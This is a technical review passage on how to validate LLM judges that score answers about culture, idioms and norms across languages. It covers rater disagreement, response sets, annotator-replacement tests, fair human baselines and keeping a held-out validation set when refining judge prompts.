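Models also make the opposite mistake of reading literal expressions as metaphors. *VIVID* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,636 Vietnamese idioms and proverbs and classifies 270 of them as purely literal. One describes a buffalo's hide, but models often read it as a comment on human character. Models can also miss the tone. They often take an expression that mocks superficial people as advice to be humble. A judge that read metaphors into literal expressions would mark down a correct answer for lacking a deeper meaning.

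### Giving the judge the meaning

*Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested how much it helps a judge to have an idiom's meaning in its prompt. GPT-4o rated Korean and Turkish example sentences, and English translations of sentences with idioms, from 1 to 3 for how well they conveyed the idiom's meaning. The table shows the Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores.

| What GPT-4o rated | Meaning in the prompt | No meaning in the prompt |
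|---|---|---|
| Example sentences | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| English translations | 0.67 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's scores for example sentences were nearly useless when it wasn't given the idiom's meaning. One Korean idiom, literally "to ride the walking foot", describes a small child learning to walk. A model without that meaning used the idiom for a woman stepping around snow on the floor of a room. A judge without the meaning can't detect the mistake from the sentence alone. Having the meaning made less difference for translations, perhaps because the original sentence gave GPT-4o some context.

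The effect is probably smaller for familiar idioms, because the researchers used only idioms that the model writing the sentences or translations had got wrong in all three versions of a multiple-choice question. By the same strict standard, GPT-4o itself knew about 72 percent of the Korean and Turkish idioms in the full dataset, compared with 91 percent of the English ones. For idioms that had an example sentence, showing the sentence raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76 to 92 percent in Korean and from 71 to 91 percent in Turkish. Including an example sentence in the reference answer may therefore help, although the study didn't test this with the judge.

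The wording of the rest of the prompt seems to matter much less. Do and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 200 explanations of Vietnamese expressions from 0 to 5 using four prompts, and compared its scores with those of two native speakers.

| Scores from | Average score | Cohen's κ with the native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4.1, basic prompt | 3.40 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1, with example explanations | 3.44 | 0.783 |
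| GPT-4.1, step-by-step reasoning | 3.70 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1, explicit criteria | 3.49 | 0.792 |

Do and colleagues chose the prompt with explicit criteria, including accuracy, completeness and how native speakers usually understand the expression. With only 200 explanations, its higher κ could easily be due to chance. The average scores are a better reason for the choice, since with step-by-step reasoning GPT-4.1's scores averaged 0.23 points higher than the native speakers'.

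The scores in this check also differ from the main results, and the gap is unexplained. GPT-4o wrote the 200 explanations, which averaged 3.49 with the chosen prompt, but its explanations averaged only 2.46 on the full benchmark. A random sample of 200 would hardly ever differ that much by chance, so the sample or the scoring must have differed in some other way. The κ of 0.79 may therefore not apply to the published scores.

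A check on Arabic found a clearer tendency towards generous scoring. In *Beyond Understanding* (2025), a judge and a human scored 220 explanations of idioms and proverbs, ten from each of 22 models, on a five-point scale. They gave the same score to 137, and the paper reasonably describes the scores as broadly consistent. Where they differed, the judge was more generous on 64 explanations and stricter on only 19.

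Made-up proverbs could be a good test of whether a judge gives high scores to invented answers. Any confident account of such a proverb's traditional meaning is wrong, so a judge that scores it highly must be relying on how plausible it sounds. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) includes fabricated Persian expressions that resemble real ones, and two native speakers confirmed that none appears in dictionaries or ordinary use. The study tried GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges on its other tasks, but these expressions could be used to test them too.

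### Slang and novels

These studies cover idioms and proverbs, and there is much less evidence about slang and literature. A written definition is probably less useful for slang, because it can go out of date and often omits the tone. For example, some models correctly identify whom *laowai* refers to but misread the word as disrespectful.

A short reference answer can't contain the evidence for every good interpretation of a novel. CARE's example answer about Cao Zhi in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* describes him as an intelligent, cultured and military figure, respected for his literary talent and noble qualities. A reader could instead call him brilliant but reckless. In the novel, his brother's men find him drunk when they come to arrest him, and he later saves himself by composing a poem within seven steps. The reference mentions neither scene, so the judge can't use it to tell this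 answer from one that cites a battle that isn't in the novel.

Researchers could solve part of this problem by requiring candidate answers to include quotations from the text. A program can check whether each quotation appears in the text, and the judge can then read the surrounding passage and decide whether it supports the claim. This would expose invented evidence, but people who know the book would still have to decide whether an interpretation is insightful.

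### High agreement on answers that few people knew

The first figure in each cell below is the share of CARE's answers that native speakers told Guo and colleagues they already knew. The second is the correlation between human raters, repeated for comparison.

| Category | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 50%; 0.84 | 70%; 0.96 | 17%; 0.99 |
| Opinion | 53%; 0.90 | 90%; 0.90 | 87%; 0.88 |
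| Social norms | 96%; 0.96 | 100%; 0.84 | 87%; 0.96 |
| Commonsense | 100%; 0.94 | 90%; 0.88 | 93%; 0.85 |
| Literacy | 56%; 0.99 | 20%; 0.97 | 23%; 0.99 |

Raters agreed most about literacy, although Arabic speakers knew only a fifth of the answers and Japanese speakers less than a quarter. In Arabic, the less people knew about a category, the more the raters agreed. This pattern mostly holds in Japanese, but not in Chinese.

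The shared reference answer could easily explain this. A rater who has never heard a proverb can still check an explanation against a one-sentence definition, and a second rater with the same definition will usually reach the same verdict. When the question is about a norm, each rater also has personal experience, which may conflict with the reference or with the other rater's experience.

Literacy answers may also be easier to score consistently, because an explanation of a proverb is often clearly right or wrong. CARE's data can't distinguish between these possible causes, since nobody rated the answers without the reference.

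If the additional raters knew as much as the speakers in the table, a Chinese rater knew roughly eight of the 15 literacy answers beforehand, and an Arab or Japanese rater only about three. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that people can apply the reference consistently, but hardly any evidence that the reference is correct.

It makes sense to divide the validation between experts and ordinary native speakers. Experts, such as lexicographers or literature teachers, can check the references and add other accepted meanings. Ordinary native speakers can then check whether the judge applies the references sensibly. These speakers should record whether they knew each answer before seeing the reference, so that researchers can report the judge's agreement separately for the questions the speakers knew. Do and colleagues did part of this. They took their definitions from two established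 dictionaries and had two native speakers with linguistic expertise review the classifications.

Searching the web can also help, but more in some languages than in others. When GPT-4o scored web pages for CARE, the best page for each Arabic literacy question averaged 7.19, almost as high as GPT-4o's own answers (7.37). For Japanese, the best pages averaged only 2.97.

### The same answer in different languages

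Guo and colleagues also translated CARE's questions and reference answers into English. Models generally scored higher in the original language, and the advantage was especially clear for literacy. This comparison is fair only if GPT-4o grades equally strictly in both languages.

Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that judges are equally reliable across languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, describes some of this research. Hada and colleagues tested GPT-4 in nine languages in 2024 and found that it tended to give high scores where people disagreed, especially in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script. MM-Eval, a benchmark from the same year, tested judges in more languages and also found that their performance varied. In 2025, Fu and Liu measured judges' consistency across 25 languages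 with Fleiss' κ, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between several raters. They treated each language as a rater and found an average of only about 0.3.

The newest judges can be much more consistent. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, gave three judges the same exam questions in 23 languages, each with a correct or incorrect answer to verify. One, Jev, returns probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of writing text. The last column of the table comes from a separate dataset, MENLO, in which people rated the quality of responses in 47 language varieties.

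| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' κ across languages | Spearman correlation with human quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | 0.31 |

GPT-6.1 was by far the most consistent judge, but it matched human quality ratings no better than the others. A judge can be consistent by applying the same poor standard in every language. The exam questions had one correct option, whereas MENLO's criteria include cultural relevance, which is closer to what CARE measures.

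The low correlations may partly reflect noise in the human ratings, because the standard for each MENLO response was an individual rating. The same judges reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.65 on summaries, for which the researchers combined the labels of three annotators.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) used translation to check its judge for language bias. The judge had scored models' answers to everyday advice questions lower in Hindi than in English. Jain and Chopra translated some answers in each language into the other, and the answers originally in English still scored higher. This is good evidence that the Hindi answers really were worse. Jain and Chopra also conclude that an answer's language doesn't affect the judge's scores, but the test can't rule out a smaller bias towards English.

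Such a bias is easy to estimate if translation doesn't change an answer's quality. Suppose the English answers are better by q points and the judge adds b points to anything in English. The English answers then lead by q + b before translation. After every answer is translated into the other language, the same answers lead by q − b, so the bias is half the difference between the two leads. If the leads are 1.2 and 0.6 points, the bias is 0.3 points and the real difference in quality is 0.9.

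Researchers could run this test on CARE's answers, but it would work badly for literacy. Translating a proverb changes the question, because a model may know "不管三七二十一" but not recognise the literal translation, "regardless of three, seven, twenty-one". If CARE's English questions contained translated proverbs, this could explain much of the literacy gap even if the judge were unbiased.

Having a judge score an answer in several languages and taking a majority vote is unreliable. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), such votes were unstable, and on two benchmarks they were substantially less accurate than the original judge. The paper's method, which trains the judge on its disagreements across languages, improved both consistency and accuracy.

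### The language of the instructions

CARE's judge prompts have English instructions, with the question and answers in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese. This arrangement is common, and *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) justifies it on the grounds that the instructions stay the same for every language and a bad translation can't affect the scores.

Liu and colleagues found that translating the instructions made little difference to Jev's accuracy, which changed from 89.4 to 89.2 percent on exam answers and from 67.4 to 67.0 percent on comparisons of two responses. Translation also made the prompts longer, and Liu and colleagues recommend English by default. The prompt's language also made almost no difference in *Jury Duty*.

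Other judges can react much more strongly. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open-weight models in 27 languages, mostly on human-written reference answers. The table shows how translated instructions changed the average score on a five-point scale, compared with a basic English prompt. The correlations are with human ratings of machine translations involving African languages, and the English figures come from a separate English prompt.

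| Judge | Change in score | Correlation, English instructions | Correlation, translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points when its instructions were translated into Yoruba, although the texts it judged were the same. Its developers trained it specifically for multilingual use, so such training does not guarantee that a judge can handle translated instructions. However, native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, and poor translations may account for part of the drop.

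Gemma's gain may have little to do with language. With the basic English prompt, it rated correct, human-written answers only 2.29 out of 5 on average, and its scores recovered with other prompts too. The correlations, which are more informative, improved slightly for three of the four judges.

Translating the text into English before judging it did worst on average. This is unsurprising when the text is itself a translation, because a second translation can hide errors in the first. Translation could also hide errors in an explanation of a proverb if the translator replaced a wrong phrase with a familiar English saying. The question, reference and answer should therefore stay in the original language. English instructions are a sensible default, but researchers should compare them with translated ones on answers that native speakers have rated.

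### Languages with little training data

Jev's inconsistency was concentrated in languages with little training data. In these languages, 10.5 percent of its verdicts were wrong where the English verdict was right, and 1.4 percent were right where the English verdict was wrong. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev accepted. These made up 8.25 percent of all the answers, compared with 1.03 percent for GPT-6.1. Half of the answers were wrong, so Jev rejected about one in six of the wrong answers in English but accepted them in the other language. A researcher who used Jev would overestimate how well models did in these languages.

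These errors vary in direction between judges and in frequency between languages. Qwen mainly rejected correct answers that it had accepted in English. Jev gave the same verdict as in English on 96.8 percent of answers in Albanian but only 77.5 percent in Yoruba. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to all languages with little training data.

Many studies don't check their judges in the languages where errors are most likely. In the survey, 23 of the 33 papers compared the judge with human or benchmark labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of these judged answers in languages with little training data. One of the three used GPT, Gemini and Claude models to score answers in Yoruba.

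## Validation when human raters disagree

Native speakers often disagree when rating answers to questions about norms and opinions, so researchers have to decide which human rating the judge should match. Most use the average or the majority label. This makes sense if the disagreement is noise, but it discards information if the raters have good reasons to differ.

### Why raters disagree

Suppose ten native speakers score the answer that Chinese people "always" address older people by a title, and their scores range from 3 to 8. Some raters may have picked a score without reading the answer. The rubric may not specify whether "always" counts as wrong information or as loose phrasing. Or the raters may come from families with different customs.

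| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | A rater scores the same answer differently on another day, or gets easy control questions wrong | Discard or repeat the ratings |
| Ambiguous question or rubric | Each rater is consistent, but their comments show that they understood the task differently | Clarify the wording and collect new ratings |
| Different norms or tastes | The difference remains after clarification and often follows region, age or upbringing | Keep the ratings and report the groups separately |

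For example, two raters from different regions might disagree about 30 of 100 answers. If each rater scores the same answers again a week later and changes only three scores, carelessness probably explains few of the disagreements. If adding a sentence to the rubric about words such as "always" reduces the disagreements from 30 to 12, most of them came from the rubric. The remaining 12 may reflect different norms, especially if other raters from the same two regions disagree in the same way.

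Many studies have too little data for such a diagnosis. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether models abandon a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each model had held its position, partly given in or fully given in. Two people labelled 30 responses, and their κ for whether the model had given in at all was 0.395, while the judge's κ with people was 0.405 to 0.469. Most disagreements between the judge and people were between neighbouring labels, so Au and Noronha attribute the disagreement to an unclear boundary between labels rather than to the judge.

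This is plausible but hard to confirm. The two raters' labels were at most one step apart 93 percent of the time, but two people choosing among the three labels at random would be that close 78 percent of the time. Mild carelessness could therefore look much like an unclear boundary. Having both raters label the 30 responses again would have helped distinguish them.

### What a single forced label hides

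*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating of an answer is reasonable. Validation studies usually make each rater choose one label per answer, then prefer the judge that most often matches the majority label.

But a rater who finds two labels defensible can report only one. Suppose raters have to call each answer "fine" or "misleading". The share who choose "misleading" is:

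c = m + fb

Here m is the share of raters who find only "misleading" defensible, b is the share who find both labels defensible, and f is the fraction of that second group who choose "misleading" when forced to pick one.

If raters must label an answer either "fine" or "misleading" and 30 percent choose "misleading", those 30 percent might accept only that label, and the rest only "fine". Or 60 percent might accept both labels, with half of them choosing "misleading", while the other 40 percent accept only "fine". Forced choices can't show whether 30 or 60 percent of raters would accept "misleading".

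When more than one label fits an answer, a judge has to choose between them, as human raters do, and it may choose differently. A judge that chooses "misleading" whenever that label fits will often disagree with raters who choose the more favorable label, even if the judge and the raters agree on which labels fit.

Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. The judge gets the same instruction and labels each answer several times. For each answer i and label k, researchers calculate the share of raters (Hᵢₖ) and the share of judge runs (Jᵢₖ) that include the label. They then compare judges by the average squared difference over n answers, where lower is better:

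MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (Jᵢₖ − Hᵢₖ)²

Response sets also help explain a disagreement. If all ten raters mark both "fine" and "misleading", each label has a share of 1, and the raters agree that either label could apply. If five mark only "fine" and five mark only "misleading", each label has a share of 0.5, and the raters are divided. If each rater had to choose one label, both cases could produce a five-to-five split.

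### Two judges that swap places

In this invented example, raters and two judges label ten answers about manners. Answers 5 to 8 contain sweeping words such as "always". All the raters think either label is defensible for these answers, but they choose "fine" when they can give only one.

| Answers | Raters, all defensible labels | Raters, forced label | Judge A, all defensible labels | Judge A, forced label | Judge B, all defensible labels | Judge B, forced label |
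|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| 5–8 | Both | Fine | Fine | Fine | Both | Misleading |
| 9 | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |
| 10 | Misleading | Misleading | Fine | Fine | Misleading | Misleading |

With forced labels, judge A looks clearly better because it matches the raters on nine answers, while judge B matches them on six. With response sets, B matches the raters on every answer, so its MSE is 0, while A's is 6/10 = 0.6. Judge A leaves out one defensible label on each of answers 5 to 8, which adds 1 to its total squared error each time. On answer 10 it includes the wrong label and leaves out the right one, which adds 2.

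A judge can't get the best score by marking both labels as defensible for every answer. A third judge that did this would get answers 5 to 8 right but have a squared error of 1 on each of the other six, so its MSE would also be 0.6.

Which judge is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. Judge B is better for finding answers that a reader could reasonably call misleading, because it flags the same six answers as the raters, while judge A flags only one. But judge A is better at predicting which label people will choose when they have to pick one.

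### How large the effect is

The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported that the usual approach selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen with response sets. That figure came from five models and one dataset of potentially toxic comments. The published version covers nine models and 11 rating tasks and reports a worst-case performance loss of 31 percent.

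Here, a judge is worse if it does less well at deciding which texts to filter out or at estimating how many texts have a certain property. In one example from a preprint with eight models, judges rated the fluency of summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on a common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error by 28 percentage points. On another task, the same judge did best on both the agreement measure and the practical test.

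The main weakness of these experiments is that the datasets contained only forced labels from people. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often a rater who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They varied this probability over the range they measured in the judges, which was 0.1 to 0.53 for fluency. The experiments are good evidence that the usual method can select a poor judge, but they don't show how often this happens with real raters.

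Researchers who already have forced labels don't need to relabel every item. In the simulations, collecting both a forced label and a response set for only 100 items was enough to estimate how raters choose when more than one label seems right. Judges selected using this estimate were almost as good as those selected using response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend removing the ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. They acknowledge that marking several labels may take raters more effort.

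Asking native speakers for a full response set, meaning every score they could defend, would be tedious on CARE's ten-point scale. It would be easier to ask for only the lowest and highest. A clearer rule about words such as "always" would also help, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement between raters who grew up with different customs.

### The alternative annotator test

Another approach is to test whether the judge could replace one of the raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) holds out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining raters about as well as the held-out rater does. The test needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 rated items.

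For numerical scores, the distance from the remaining raters is:

d(x, i, j) = √[Σ (xᵢ − hᵢₖ)² / (m − 1)]

Here xᵢ is the score that the judge or the held-out rater j gives answer i, m is the number of raters, and the sum runs over the scores hᵢₖ of all raters except j. Suppose three raters give an answer 6, 7 and 9 points, and the judge gives it 7:

| Held-out rater | Other raters' scores | Judge's distance | Held-out rater's distance | Closer to the others |
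|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (6 points) | 7 and 9 | 1.41 | 2.24 | Judge |
| B (7 points) | 6 and 9 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| C (9 points) | 6 and 7 | 0.71 | 2.55 | Judge |

Over all the answers, ρⱼᶠ is the share on which the judge is at least as close to the others as rater j, and ρⱼʰ is the share on which rater j is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against rater j if a statistical test supports:

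ρⱼᶠ > ρⱼʰ − ε

The margin ε accounts for a model costing less than human raters. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters after a correction for testing several of them.

A judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than a person. Suppose the judge is at least as close as a rater on 70 percent of answers, the rater is at least as close as the judge on 75 percent, and ε is 0.2. With 100 answers, the judge would win against this rater at the usual 5 percent level before the correction (p ≈ 0.02). With 50 answers, it wouldn't (p ≈ 0.08). So a judge may fail the test only because the validation set was too small.

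To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average ρⱼᶠ over all the raters and interpret the result as the probability that the judge is as good as or better than a randomly chosen rater. This average is easy to understand, but ties alone can make it high, and they are common with yes/no labels. Reporting the average of ρⱼʰ beside it would show how often ties occur.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four kinds of prompt on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This count is fairly generous, because it is easier to find one pass among up to 24 combinations than to pass with a judge chosen in advance.

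*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the original test's requirement that the same people rate every item. It repeatedly draws at least three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's α falls. By default, disagreement (1 − α) may rise by at most a tenth. If the human ratings reach an α of 0.60, the ratings that include the judge's must stay above 0.56. If the human ratings reach 0.90, the limit is 0.89.

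Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. A researcher therefore can't assume a judge will pass on a new kind of question. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the raters' own α is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared view for the judge to match.

### When all the raters share a blind spot

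Neither test can detect a mistake shared by all the raters. Suppose they are all students in large cities, and they give 9 points to an answer that recommends using first names with colleagues. Older people elsewhere might give it 4. A judge would have to give 9 to do perfectly and would fail by giving 4, even if 4 better reflected the country as a whole. Collecting more ratings from the same group would only make this result more certain.

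Including a minority in the rater pool may not help much either. Suppose eight city raters give an answer 8 points, two rural raters give it 4, and the judge gives it 8. When the test holds out a rural rater, eight of the nine remaining raters are from the city, so the judge's distance from them is 1.3 and the rural rater's is 3.8. If this pattern holds over many answers, the judge will easily beat the two rural raters, even though its scores don't reflect their norms, because the test penalises them for disagreeing with the majority.

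Calderon and colleagues propose modifying their test to respect minority opinions. When the judge should match every group of raters, Omar and colleagues recommend running their test separately within each group. This requires at least three ratings per answer from every group, and it helps only with groups that the researchers thought to recruit. Only outside evidence, such as ratings from another region or a survey of actual behaviour, can reveal a blind spot that all the raters share.

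### A fair human baseline for disputed answers

Averages have the same effect as the majority labels in Ayad and colleagues' study: they are easier to match than one person's ratings, so they can make a judge look better than people. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of r and the raters are equally reliable, a rater's correlation with the average of K other raters is:

r_K = r / √[r + (1 − r)/K]

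With r = 0.5 and K = 5, a single person's ratings would correlate at about 0.65 with the average. A judge that correlates at 0.6 with the average is therefore slightly worse than a single person, even though people correlate at only 0.5 with each other.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, show how much this matters with real ratings, though their data come from software development. One dataset contains 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe changes to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, their scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. These are the results for that half:

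| Comparison | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the median of all six raters | 0.63 |
| The six raters with each other | 0.40 |
| Each held-out rater with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's 0.63 is slightly above the fairer baseline of 0.57, but the difference is not statistically significant. Comparing it with 0.40 instead makes GPT-4 seem far better than people. Over all the messages, GPT-4 was slightly below the human baseline (0.75 against 0.78).

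Validating a judge on items chosen because raters disagreed can also make it look better than it is. On code summaries that three people had all scored differently, GPT-4-turbo agreed fairly well with the median score (0.41 to 0.45), while the people's agreement with each other was close to zero. He et al. then treated one of the three raters as the judge and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. This rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

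When researchers select answers because certain raters disagree on them, those raters are guaranteed to have low agreement on those answers, which gives an advantage to any rater who had no part in the selection. To avoid this, researchers can use one group of raters to identify the disputed answers and another to measure agreement on them, which takes at least six raters per answer.

Across all items, the best judges from the three original studies scored below the human baseline on every criterion, although the difference for code readability wasn't significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. These results may not apply to answers about culture, but the same statistical problems can arise wherever several people rate each answer.

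He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement:

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

For each item, Dᵢ is the judge's average distance from the human scores, Cᵢ is the average distance between two people's scores, and Rᵢ is a random scorer's expected distance from the human scores. The weight wᵢ is Rᵢ − Cᵢ, or zero if that is negative. An HCA of 0 means the judge does no better than random scoring, and 1 means its scores are as close to people's scores as those are to each other.

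In the paper's worked example, three people score three items. They give the first item 5, 5 and 5, the second 4, 4 and 3, and the third 1, 3 and 5. The first item has a weight of 2 and the second 0.67. The third has no weight because the people's scores are further from each other than from a random scorer's. A judge that gives 4 to both the first and second items has an HCA of 0.60, whatever it gives the third.

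This is sensible if the disagreement on the third item is noise. It would be a poor choice for an opinion question on which people hold opposing views, because the judge's score for the answer would hardly count. A high HCA would then mainly show that the judge does well on the less disputed answers.

In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had models write interviews with people from ten cultures, then used a judge to decide whether the interviewer sounded like an insider or an outsider. They chose OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge because of its agreement with two expert annotators. The experts agreed imperfectly with each other, with a κ of about 0.60, and the best judge reached about 0.53 with them.

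The judge therefore agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but the experts' κ of 0.60 also suggests that the boundary between insider and outsider is unclear. Two experts are too few for the alternative annotator test, and the judge's κ of 0.53 is probably slightly too high because the judge was chosen as the best of several on the same annotated interviews.

The study's main result is that the judge found an outsider's perspective in 6.5 percent of GPT-4o's interviews set in the United States and in 72.5 percent of those set in Papua New Guinea. Random errors can't explain this gap, because errors that were equally common for both countries would shrink it. But the measured gap would be too large if the judge treated unfamiliar cultural references as a sign of an outsider more often than people did. Reporting κ separately for each culture would help to detect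 this.

### Predicting the majority or the spread

Researchers can ask a judge to predict the most common rating or the whole spread of ratings. Suppose ten people all give one answer 6 points, while five of them give another answer 4 points and the other five give it 8. Both answers average 6 points, but the spread of ratings distinguishes them.

A common measure for comparing spreads is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

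KL = Σₖ hₖ log(hₖ / jₖ)

Here hₖ is the share of people who choose label k, and jₖ is the share or probability that the judge assigns to it. A divergence of 0 means a perfect match. Suppose 60 percent of people call an answer "fine" and 40 percent call it "misleading". One judge assigns these labels 90 and 10 percent, and another assigns them 55 and 45 percent. Both judges predict the majority label correctly, but the first has a divergence of 0.31 and the second only 0.005.

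The order of people and judge in the formula matters, because this version strongly penalises a judge that assigns almost no probability to a label that many people choose. Guerdan and colleagues found that this version often selected the best judges when only forced labels were available, and that the reverse version did worse. This version came close to their response-set method as long as no more than about 20 to 30 percent of raters who had chosen one label would also have accepted the other.

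The spread of scores from running a judge many times may not reflect disagreement among people. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges' ratings agreed poorly over repeated runs with the same prompt. A judge's scores might vary between 5 and 7 for both answers in the example above, although people agree completely on the first and are sharply divided on the second. Researchers should check whether the judge's scores vary more on answers where people's scores do. Making the judge give the same answer the same score on every run lowered its agreement with people, so it isn't a good solution.

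Researchers could ask the judge what share of people in a country would give each score, instead of repeating the question. They would still have to test the estimates, because models tend to underestimate how much norms differ between societies and may also underestimate how much they differ within a country.

Measuring the spread also takes more raters per answer. If 60 percent of a population would call an answer "fine", a group of five raters will have the opposite majority about 32 percent of the time. The share of "fine" labels in such a group has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which falls to 11 with 20 raters. With 1,000 ratings, researchers can have five people rate each of 200 answers or 20 people rate each of 50. Five raters per answer makes more sense for entity questions, where one answer is usually right. Twenty is probably better for opinion questions, because five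 people can't show reliably whether a judge has captured a 60–40 split.

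## Refining and testing a judge prompt

Researchers rarely keep the first version of a judge prompt. They compare its scores with human ratings, change the wording and compare again. If they use the same answers every time, the prompt can fit those answers without getting better at judging new ones. To detect this, researchers need to set aside some rated answers and test the prompt on them once the wording is final.

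### Choosing and rating the answers

The first step is to choose answers for native speakers to rate. The sample should include every culture and question category that the judge will score, because a judge that agrees well with native speakers on one may agree poorly on another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, for example, four judges' scores correlated with Hausa ratings at 0.67 to 0.80, but with amaXhosa ratings at only 0.26 to 0.33.

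The sample also needs bad, middling and good answers from several models. Researchers need bad answers to test whether the judge detects serious mistakes, but if there are too many, a judge can get a high correlation even if it can't rank the good ones. Vo and Koyejo spread their 400 audited answers across all ten models they were studying. A deliberately mixed sample isn't typical of what models write, so it's best to report agreement separately for each quality level.

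Native speakers should rate the answers before anyone sees the judge's scores. A rater who knows that the judge gave an answer 9 points may hesitate to give it 4, which would raise agreement without making the judge better. Researchers who know the scores may also be quicker to discard a rating as careless when it conflicts with the judge's. Arif and colleagues hid the judges' labels and the name of the model that wrote each response from their annotators.

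### Keeping a validation set

Next, researchers divide the rated answers into a development set, which they use to revise the prompt, and a validation set, which they set aside for the final test. All answers to the same question belong in the same set. Otherwise, a rule written for one answer about wedding dresses could help the judge rate another answer to the same question in the validation set, and the final test would be too easy.

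The validation set is necessary even if every revision seems sensible. Suppose ten prompts would each match human ratings on 80 percent of answers in the long run, and their errors are independent. On a sample of 100 answers, the highest-scoring prompt will match on about 86 percent on average, by chance. Real prompts for the same judge share many errors, so this chance increase is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of prompts tried.

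Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, provide a good example. They took local facts about Czechia and Slovakia from CUS-QA, replaced some with false or fictional ones, and had nine models turn the facts into sentences. Judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithful each text was to the facts supplied. The researchers rated 648 texts themselves, without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. They revised the judge prompt on 540 of these texts, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, and then tried the final prompt on several models:

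| Judge | Weighted κ on 540 development texts | Weighted κ on 108 held-back texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the new texts, and Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting. With only 108 texts, chance may explain part of the drop. But the other judges did about as well as before, so the new texts weren't simply harder.

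Researchers should run the final test only once. If they revise the prompt again after a disappointing result, the validation set has become part of development, and they need newly rated answers for another test.

A judge can do well in testing and still make an error that matters for the study. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to false facts than to true ones. False facts lowered faithfulness scores by 0.18 points when DeepSeek was the judge and by 0.05 when Kimi was. But Kimi scored texts 0.35 points higher than people did when the facts were true and only 0.16 points higher when they were false. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the effect that Kimi measured, so the effect may come entirely from the judge.

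A study of culture could have the same problem if it compares answers in two languages, or answers from a model before and after training. Researchers can check for it by calculating the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings separately for each group of answers.

### Revising the prompt

The largest disagreements in the development set are a good place to start, because one clearer sentence in the rubric, such as one about words like "always", may resolve many of them. It helps to change one thing at a time and rescore the whole development set after each change, because an edit that fixes one category can make the judge less accurate on another.

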